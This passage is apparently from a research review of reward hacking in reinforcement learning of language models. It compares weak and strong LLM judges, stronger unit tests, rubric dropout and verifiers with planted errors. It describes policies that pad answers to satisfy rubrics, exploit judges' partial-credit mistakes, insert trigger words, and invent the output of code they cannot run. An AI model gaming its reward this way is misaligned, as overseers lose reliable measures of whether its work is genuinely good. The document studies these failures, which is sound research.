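The role of model size is less clear. Zhang also had two far larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, write programs for the MBPP problems without any further training. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.0% of DeepSeek's and 13.6% of MiMo's failed the stronger ones, compared with 15.3% for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger models were not much less likely to write a disputed program when simply trying to solve the problem. A larger model might still learn to exploit the tests faster if they supplied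 its reward, but neither experiment tested that.

Stronger tests also help only if the policy sometimes writes a correct program. Zhang looked at the problems where every passing program in the initial audit had been disputed. GRPO could learn from a group under the original tests if some of its programs passed and others failed, but only 15% of those groups contained even one program that passed both suites. In most of the others, all eight programs would have failed the stronger tests, and GRPO would have made no update. The policy would no longer be rewarded for the mistake, but it wouldn't learn the solution. Liu and colleagues' model could already fix nearly half of the benchmark's bugs, so it probably produced more correct fixes that the stronger tests could reward.

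These explanations are compatible, and neither experiment tested them separately. Training Zhang's models on only the 77 flagged problems would start to separate them and take little compute.

### Errors that the stronger tests still accept

Both experiments provide better evidence on whether stronger tests reduce gaming than on whether they relocate it, because neither categorized the exploits that remained under the stronger tests. Liu and colleagues also didn't identify which exploits their policy used under the original tests. Their evidence for a reduction is indirect. The policy trained on the strengthened tests became better at fixing new bugs, but they didn't track how much of its reward was unearned, so gaming could also have begun after the last comparison.

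In Zhang's main runs with the stronger tests, 494 of the 39,584 rewarded programs, or 1.25%, failed the original tests. Zhang didn't classify these programs as exploits or honest mistakes. When the longer runs are included, they came from just 25 problems. Under the original tests, about 15% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs failed the stronger ones. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the original suite's three tests catch far fewer mistakes than the stronger suite's 105, and many errors that the stronger suite missed would have passed the original one too.

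The evaluation tests could also hide relocation. Zhang scored new problems with the same kind of generated tests that had supplied the stronger reward, so a type of error that those tests tend to miss could go unnoticed in both training and evaluation. Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, whose tests accept some wrong fixes, as Rajan's audit showed. If the policy trained on the original tests had learned to write patches that satisfy lenient tests, the leniency of SWE-bench Verified would have raised its score, and the true benefit of the strengthened tests would be larger than 3.6 points. But the same leniency could also hide any new exploit that the policy trained on the strengthened tests had found.

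## Training the same model on weaker and stronger rubric judges

A rubric judge gives a separate verdict on every criterion, which shows where a policy's reward comes from in more detail than a single pass or fail. Mahmoud and colleagues used these verdicts in the most direct test so far of whether a stronger LLM judge reduces gaming. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. In each field, two runs used the same questions, rubrics and settings, and differed only in the judge that supplied the reward.

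For each response, the judge marks every criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). A desirable criterion has a positive weight w, and an undesirable one, such as "recommends an unsafe dose", has a negative weight. The reward is

R = [sum of w × g over desirable criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over undesirable criteria] / sum of all |w|

Every weight in the training rubrics was positive, so the second sum was always zero.

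The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but never supplied a reward. The table shows each judge's errors on the untrained model's responses, measured against the panel's majority vote, alongside what happened in training.

| Field and training judge | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | Verdicts that wrongly refused it | Exploitation rate during training |
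|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

### How the exploitation rate works

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the exploitation rate on 300 test questions every 25 steps. This rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the whole panel rejects.

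Here is an invented rubric for a question about a child's fever.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the dose depends on the child's weight | 4 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Names two warning signs that need urgent care | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Advises giving fluids | 2 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
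| Warns against aspirin | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

The reward rises from 0.4 to 1.0. The new credits have a total weight of 6, and the panel unanimously rejects half of that weight, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The aspirin criterion doesn't count as an error because one panel member accepts it. The measure is therefore conservative, since it misses any exploit that fools at least one panel member.

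Some of the exploitation rate comes from ordinary mistakes that would occur without gaming. On the untrained model's medical answers, the panel members credited about 29% of the rubric weight on average. With the error rates above, GPT-4o-mini would credit roughly 29 − 7 + 10 = 32%, and about three in ten of its credits would be wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives about 16% wrong credits. These estimates are rough, partly because they mix weighted and unweighted shares. But they suggest that the strong judge's medical exploitation rate stayed close to what its ordinary errors would produce, while the weak judge's rate rose to about twice that level.

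The rate could also rise because a policy has run out of real improvements, so accidental errors make up a larger share of its few new credits. That can't fully explain the rise under the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's reward for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

Larger policies gamed the weak judge at similar rates. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These earned more reward from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. Neither was trained against the strong judge, so the results don't show whether a more capable policy would find errors in GPT-OSS-120B that the small one missed.

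### How long the strong judge held up

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, gave a second measure of progress. GPT-4.1 scored both medical policies on the same 1,000 conversations.

| Step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
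| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

By these figures, the weak-judge policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, while the paper's main text gives a quarter. The strong-judge policy had levelled off by step 350, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe it as improving through the final checkpoint. The small dip afterwards could be noise, but it could also be the start of a slow decline, because curves like those Gao and colleagues measured are nearly flat around their peak.

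Longer training might have changed the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues reserved the same strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, for measurement, and their policies learned to fool it with made-up reasons for refusing requests. Its scores for those policies rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Mahmoud and colleagues stopped training before step 500. The tasks, policies and batch sizes differ too much to compare step counts directly, but the judge has a serious weakness that a policy with 8 billion parameters can learn to exploit.

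Each combination of field and judge also had only one training run. The contrast between the judges appeared in both fields, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but the exact steps and rates could change with another random seed.

### Fewer errors of the same kinds

To check whether gaming had relocated within the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs by the mistake the judge had made. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as in the example with two warning signs. In 35%, it treated something as stated when the answer had only implied it or left out a required explanation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related claim or a mention of the right topic instead of the required claim.

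The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge wrongly gave credit only about twice as often as the strong one in medicine and four times as often in science. The counting rules differ, but training seems to have widened the gap between the judges. Comparing them only on the untrained model's responses would therefore have understated the benefit of the stronger judge.

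The stable proportions are good evidence against a move to a different kind of judging mistake, but weaker evidence about what the policy was doing, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out the answer's topic and content when it described each error for the classification. A policy could, for instance, switch from vague safety warnings to incomplete lists of symptoms, and both would count as partly met criteria. Ruling out that kind of relocation would require grouping the answers by the tactic they used.

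### Meeting the rubric with worse answers

A policy can also raise its reward without any judging error if the rubric omits something that matters. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the final medical policy trained on the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

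| Rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | After training with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |

The rubrics create an incentive for longer answers. About 90% of their weight is for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

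Answers to the same question tended to contain more false claims at checkpoints where they met more of the "include something" criteria (a correlation of 0.20). The fraction of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting those criteria (−0.01), so much of the extra error may come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Showing that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline would require training on rebalanced rubrics, which they leave to future work.

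The judging instructions may also exaggerate the decline. The panel had no rubric for the particular question, but its general instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. These instructions almost guarantee that judges will mark down long answers. Patients or doctors might weigh completeness differently, but the experiment included no ratings from them.

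Still, the result makes the HealthBench scores harder to interpret. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's criteria is also for including something, so a policy that learns to add content can score higher there too. In a comparison on HealthBench questions without the rubric, the trained policy's overall rating was 0.24 points below the untrained model's. That difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that quality improved as much as the HealthBench score, which rose from 0.21 to 0.32.

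The comparison between judges suggests that gaming did not move from the judge's mistakes to the rubric's omissions, although this looks like such a move. If preventing judging errors had pushed the policy towards padding, the policy trained with the strong judge should have padded more, but its answers grew less. In medicine, answers grew 4.1-fold under the weak judge and 2.8-fold under the strong one, and in science 2.4-fold and 1.6-fold. The overall rating without a rubric also fell less under the strong judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Both policies could exploit the omissions from the start, and the stronger judge reduced the damage without removing it.

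### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric for a question into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer when it can see the rubric and when it sees only the question. The gap is

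Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Suppose the average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, so Δ is −0.3. If the policy learns to write answers that meet the rubric without seeing it, the average without the rubric might rise to −1.0, which brings Δ to −0.1. If the policy instead learns habits that score well with the training judge but don't meet the rubric's criteria, Δ levels off or falls.

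The signal works because the untrained model can already follow a rubric it can see. When the untrained model had the criteria, the panel gave its medical answers a reward of 0.75, whereas the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without them. The quality of answers written with the rubric also stayed roughly constant in both weak-judge runs, so Δ had a stable target.

In all four runs, Δ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that mostly rise together will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is a harder test. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, while the weak judges' own rewards gave no reason to stop training before the end. The two peaks came at the same step with the 14-billion-parameter policy, and Δ peaked 75 steps before the panel's reward with the 32-billion-parameter policy.

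This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record can't reveal false positives, because Δ depends on the meaning of the criteria as well as the rewards. But Δ can't reveal what the criteria leave out. Under the strong judge, Δ kept rising towards the end of training even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model.

### Mistakes that the panel shares

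The exploitation rate is only accurate if the panel's judgments are. The panel's members come from three companies, and each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. We would expect high agreement from accurate judges, but also from judges that make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap on a classification task and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. A panel of three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) = 1.7 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors correlated less between different models (0.24 on average)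 than between two copies of one model trained with different random seeds (0.36 to 0.39), so mixing models reduces the overlap but leaves much of it.

Shared mistakes are especially important here because the unanimity rule excludes from the exploitation rate any exploit that fools both GPT-OSS-120B and at least one panel member. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4 both come from OpenAI, so an exploit of one may be more likely to work on the other. GPT-4o-mini is also from OpenAI, but it is older and much easier to fool in ways the panel catches. A flat exploitation rate under the strong judge could therefore hide a growing exploit that would have shown up in the rate under the weak judge.

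Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts. On a score that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members got 79.7 to 80.9 in medicine, GPT-OSS-120B got 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini got 76.3. This confirms that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge. But the panel members and GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, so when they disagree, the panel isn't clearly right, and some of the errors counted against GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against any of these judges, so the comparison doesn't test how the panel handles exploits.

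### Other comparisons of judge strength

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) varied the judge across more sizes and model families, but without rubrics. The policies solved GSM8K problems, and the judges decided whether each solution was correct without seeing the reference answer. Wang measured how far each judge was fooled on a scale where 0 means it accepts as many wrong answers as before training and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer.

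With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and Qwen2.5 judges, this measure averaged 0.98 late in training for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 0.82 for the 3-billion one and 0.37 for the 7-billion one. It first reached 0.3 after about 14, 17 and 49 steps, respectively. The policy fooled the largest judge later and less, which suggests that the stronger judge reduced gaming as well as delaying it. Judges of similar size from other families did worse, at 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were mostly fluent, with an ordinary mistake, and were quite unlike master keys.

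Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that better separated right from wrong answers before training were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69). They also tended to be fooled later, but this trend could not be distinguished from chance. Even the best judge didn't produce a detectably better policy. A small policy's accuracy on new problems stayed at 33% under the 7-billion-parameter judge and fell to 9% under the 1.5-billion one. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't clearly help the small policy either, although it raised a larger policy's accuracy by about five points.

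The results from Liu, Yu and colleagues look more like delay alone. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give a score without reasoning first, then trained policies against them for up to 1,200 steps. Larger judges generally postponed gaming and led to a higher peak, but every policy was gaming severely by the end. Giving the largest judge a rubric written by GPT-OSS-120B raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the policy still gamed it. Mahmoud and colleagues used a far larger model as their strong judge, and their runs were less than half as long. Either difference could explain their better outcome.

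A judge may also do better with help from a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems for a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy quickly learned to game the judge when the judge worked alone. With a second model arguing against the policy's answers, the same judge remained accurate throughout training and the policy reached a higher peak accuracy. The critic also needs constraints, because it can learn to win by misleading the judge.

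### Changing the criteria during training

If a fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target, one option is to vary which criteria count toward the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first reproduced the weak-judge result with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, again using GPT-4o-mini for the reward. On separate benchmarks scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the policy's medical score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The policy's science score on these benchmarks fell 21.5 points from its peak.

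Yang and colleagues then dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a given question. A stock phrase that satisfied only one criterion therefore earned nothing on steps where that criterion was dropped. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still peaked near step 200 but then fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5, so the decline was shallower but began no later. To check whether the collapse was only postponed, they extended the runs to two passes through the data, and the advantage persisted. They did only one run per setting, and dropping criteria did not correct the judge's errors, so the policy could still exploit them whenever the relevant criteria counted.

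Other methods add new criteria as the policy changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a stronger model compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into additional criteria. Policies trained this way beat policies trained on fixed human rubrics in an evaluation that used none of the new criteria. *RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single revision by continuing training from the same checkpoint, once with the old rubric and once with the revised one. The revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

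These gains may not come from reduced gaming. *RARE* also tracks how criteria stop being useful once all eight answers in a group satisfy them, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Replacing those criteria would help even if no answer had exploited the rubric. The benefit isn't reliable either. In *EvoRubric* (2026), models trained with rubrics that an outside model revised during training averaged 53.19 over five benchmarks, compared with 52.90 for fixed rubrics. In a second set of runs, the averages were 59.07 and 59.05.

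Some systems revise their rubrics to counter exploits. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu, which trains models to write research reports, adds negative criteria for gaming that it detects during training. The rubric editor in *AMARIS* (2026) rewrites the wording that allowed an exploit and adds a penalty, which it increases if its records show that the exploit has appeared before. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such revisions respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced. By then, training has rewarded the exploit, and the editor still has to recognise it as one. A judge that consults only the rubric may not recognise padding as an exploit if it satisfies every criterion.

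## Experiments that plant known errors in the verifier

The two judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared differed in both how many errors they made and which ones, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. Other researchers have separated the two by adding known errors to an exact checker and training a policy on the altered version. They also score every response with the original checker, so they can track the true reward throughout training.

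A random error depends only on whether the response is correct, as when a verifier reverses 10% of its verdicts by chance. A systematic error depends on something in the response or the question, such as a word or a format, so a policy may learn to trigger or avoid it. Errors can also make a verifier score responses too high or too low.

### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. In their main runs, they chose some groups of responses at random and reversed every test result in them. With 20% of groups reversed, the average reward on 90 new problems stayed within a percentage point of the 0.890 the model reached with correct results. With 30% reversed, it was two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences. At 20%, the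 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing all the results in a group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It exactly reverses every adjustment in the group, so with 20% of groups reversed, 80% of the updates push the right way, 20% push the wrong way, and 60% of the signal survives on average. It also can't create a signal where there was none, because if every response in a group fails, reversing the results makes them all pass, and GRPO still makes no update. By contrast, if only one of those failures passes by mistake, that wrong response gets the whole positive adjustment.

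Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of reversing 10% of the results. The table gives the final reward on new problems.

| What they reversed together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group of responses | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

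Errors that hit individual responses cost two to five points, although most of these figures come from only one or two runs.

Tolerance for wrong rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Qwen models may be a misleading test case. In other work they cite, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama or OLMo. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

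### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. They varied the verifier's false positive and false negative rates separately from 0% to 50% and concluded that false negatives do more harm.

The curves they fitted to their results support this only weakly. For the larger model, the curve puts accuracy 2.3 points lower when the verifier rejects half of all correct answers than when it accepts half of all wrong ones. For the smaller model, false positives are worse by 4.4 points. The larger model's curve also peaks at a false positive rate of about 30%, where accuracy is well above its value for a perfect verifier. This peak is more likely to come from a bad fit than from a real benefit of errors, and they ran each setting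 only once.

Rad and colleagues, however, found false positives more harmful than false negatives at the same value of J. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found them more harmful. Averaged over three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO lost 0.6 points over six benchmarks when the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers and 1.6 points when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. Which error does more harm may depend on how often the policy is right. If only one answer in ten is correct, a 10% false positive rate makes nearly half of all rewards undeserved, while a 10% false negative rate removes one reward in ten.

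Mitsuhashi and colleagues also tested whether more computing power can make up for a noisy verifier. Each doubling of the number of attempts per question added about 3.4 points for the larger model, but with equal attempts, the noisy runs generally scored lower than runs with a perfect verifier. The larger model did better with 30% errors in both directions and 64 attempts than with a perfect verifier and four attempts. Extra attempts can therefore offset random errors, but it takes many more of them.

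### The same model with random and systematic errors

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested both kinds of error on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. With an exact verifier, 80 steps of training raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. When the verifier reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%. When the verifier checked only the format of the answer, the model used the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5%.

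Correct answers still earn more on average under these reversals, as they do under the random errors in Rad and colleagues' analysis. GRPO's rescaling makes up for the smaller difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers, so the reversals only add variation between updates, which larger samples average out. With 30% of verdicts reversed, that variation was large enough to reduce the gain, and the policy kept 61% of it in one run and 83% in the other.

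Averaging helps only in training, where each mistaken verdict is one of thousands. Hou also used the verifier with 10% of its verdicts reversed to pick the best of 32 answers, and this selection lost 43% of the possible gain. Here a single mistaken verdict can decide the final answer.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues planted a wider range of systematic errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an exact checker, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90% in 500 steps.

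| Planted error | What happened to true reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common way of setting out equations | Delay, then nearly the same final level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts any answer close enough to the right number | Plateau below the normal level |
| Accepts close answers only if they are too high, or only if they are too low | Lower than with the full range, sometimes collapsing |
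| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse |

The overall error rate is almost useless for predicting how the verifier's errors affect training here. The check that rejected English at first rejected nearly all correct answers, yet it only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Neither model learned to get sums wrong from the false negatives.

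The one-sided check accepted only half the range that the two-sided check did, so it made fewer errors at the start, but it led to worse results. The two-sided check rewards guesses that are too high and too low equally, while the one-sided check rewards errors in only one direction. Training against the one-sided check therefore probably pushes the policy steadily away from the right answer.

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with exact rewards, 64.3% when "Certainly" was rewarded, and 0.6% when "python" was rewarded. Accuracy was higher with "Certainly" than with "python" because the policy simply added "Certainly" to an ordinary and mostly correct solution. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output.

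Egashira and colleagues measure this association with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the responses that contain the pattern, calculated from the exact reward. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A word that appears in the two correct responses and one of the wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33.

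They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rarer phrases usually had weaker effects. Those that tended to appear in correct answers still became more common during training, and true reward levelled off, while those that tended to appear in wrong answers became rarer and did no harm. This agrees with the theory that an exploit resembling correct work can spread along with it. However, all the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so the experiment gives little evidence about exploits that a policy produces once in a thousand attempts.

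Occasional exact checks helped with the milder failures. When one step in ten used an exact checker, training was delayed instead of stalling at a plateau. Preventing a collapse required an exact check on every second step. Even then, in most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The damaged verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with exact checks.

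### An exact score for explanations

Explanations, unlike arithmetic answers, usually can't be scored exactly, but in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V and colleagues built a task where they can. An access policy, which is an ordered list of rules, allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool. The rules use ten features of the request, such as the user's role, the login level and the destination. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. The language model is given the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

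A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values settles the decision whatever the other features are. It is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. The true score combines two quantities:

- precision (P), the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason
- recall (R), the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation cites

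The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. For instance, one explanation from the experiment cited eight features, including all three that mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 0.55.

Arunkumar V and colleagues damaged this scoring in seven ways. The outcome-only version checks only whether the decision is right. The sufficiency version checks whether the cited features settle the decision and ignores any that are unnecessary. The recall-only version leaves out precision. A fourth version randomly misreads which features the explanation cites, and a fifth confuses related features. The sixth uses an outdated policy with one rule missing, and the seventh uses an LLM judge instead of a fixed program to identify the cited features.

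### Selection error

Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error. For pairs of explanations with different true scores, this is how often the verifier gave the worse one the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A verifier that always ranks pairs correctly has an error of 0, and one that guesses has an error of 0.5. They wrote the explanations specifically for this test, including faithful ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with every feature. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average.

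They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier, starting from a fine-tuned version with a true score of 0.731. The table shows true scores on 96 cases from policies the model had not seen in training. Entries with two numbers come from two runs.

| Verifier used as reward | Selection error | Average score minus true score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
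| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
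| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

### Padding, and a verifier that stopped teaching

The policy trained on the sufficiency check learned to pad its explanations with extra features. In the first run, the check scored the final policy at 0.940 on the unseen cases, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Arunkumar V and colleagues predicted this rise before the runs. The explanations became slightly shorter in words, so a monitor that tracked only word count would have missed the exploit.

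The recall-only check uses a different formula but led to the same exploit. Its score reached 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692. Replacing one check with another doesn't help if both ignore the same fault. With the exact score, which penalises unnecessary features, the number of citations fell instead.

The outcome-only check failed differently, by giving the policy almost nothing to learn from. Almost every response stated the right decision, so all eight responses in a group usually got full marks. The policy received no update on 137 of the 150 steps, and its true score ended at 0.714, about where it began. With so few updates, the check's high selection error didn't lead to a new exploit.

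The LLM judge did no measurable harm. At the start of training it gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, well above their true average of 0.731, so Arunkumar V and colleagues informally expected gaming. But the judge rarely misranked pairs of test explanations, and the trained policy scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the two exact runs. This was a single run, and the judge's task was easy because it only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, while a program did the rest of the scoring. The rubric judges in the medical runs had far more room for error.

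The outdated policy shows most clearly why ranking matters more than the scores. By the end of training, this verifier scored responses 0.31 too low in one run and 0.38 too low in the other, but the policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with exact rewards. Lowering every score in a group equally doesn't change GRPO's updates.

### Over-generous and over-strict verifiers

Arunkumar V and colleagues define damage as the average final score under exact rewards minus the final score under the damaged verifier. In their first set of runs, damage was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps that produced an update. The constant of proportionality was 1.81 for over-generous verifiers and 0.77 for over-strict ones, so the same amount of wrong ranking that reached the policy did 2.3 times as much damage with an over-generous verifier as with an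 over-strict one.

The weighting by updates matters. The recall-only check and the 15% misreading rate have almost the same selection error and did similar damage (0.179 for the recall-only check, 0.193 and 0.223 for the two misreading runs). But the recall-only check did this damage with half as many updates, because in the rest every response in a group received the same reward. A plausible reason is that an over-generous verifier pulls the policy towards one rewarded habit, while random misreadings pull it in many directions.

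These misreadings still did much more harm than the random errors in Plesner and colleagues' study. Each explanation has ten chances to be misread, so a 15% misreading rate affects about 80% of responses. The optimizer also mattered. In an earlier version that didn't limit the size of each update, the true score collapsed to 0.083 at the same misreading rate.

### What replicated

Arunkumar V and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in different software and ran it in eight more configurations, using Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency check lowered the true score relative to exact rewards in all ten of their comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The recall-only check lowered it more than the sufficiency check did under the same conditions (0.122 compared with 0.083).

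Over-generous verifiers again did more harm than over-strict ones. This time the difference appeared even without the weighting, because the 15% misreading rate caused a drop of only 0.018. The estimated ratio was 3.2, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the experiment is much better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

The amount of damage did not replicate. The sufficiency check caused average damage of 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Arunkumar V and colleagues tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and longer training, but none explained the gap. Repeating the outcome-only run with a new seed also raised its damage from 0.019 to 0.094, so a verifier that no longer provides a learning signal isn't reliably harmless.

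They also tested the original padding policy on 80 cases from five real access policies. It still cited nearly every relevant feature and many unnecessary ones, yet its overall score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models they compared. The scores were too close to rank the models reliably, but padding clearly did not show up as a lower score. On these simpler access policies, the gain in recall outweighed the loss of precision, so the padding was visible only when the two were reported separately.

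### What the policy is able to exploit

One result from the replication suggests that a nearly harmless verifier flaw can become harmful when the policy is more capable. The sufficiency check did almost no damage (0.017) when training started from a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini. When Arunkumar V and colleagues started from a better fine-tuned version, which raised the true score under exact rewards from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage rose to 0.087 with the same verifier.

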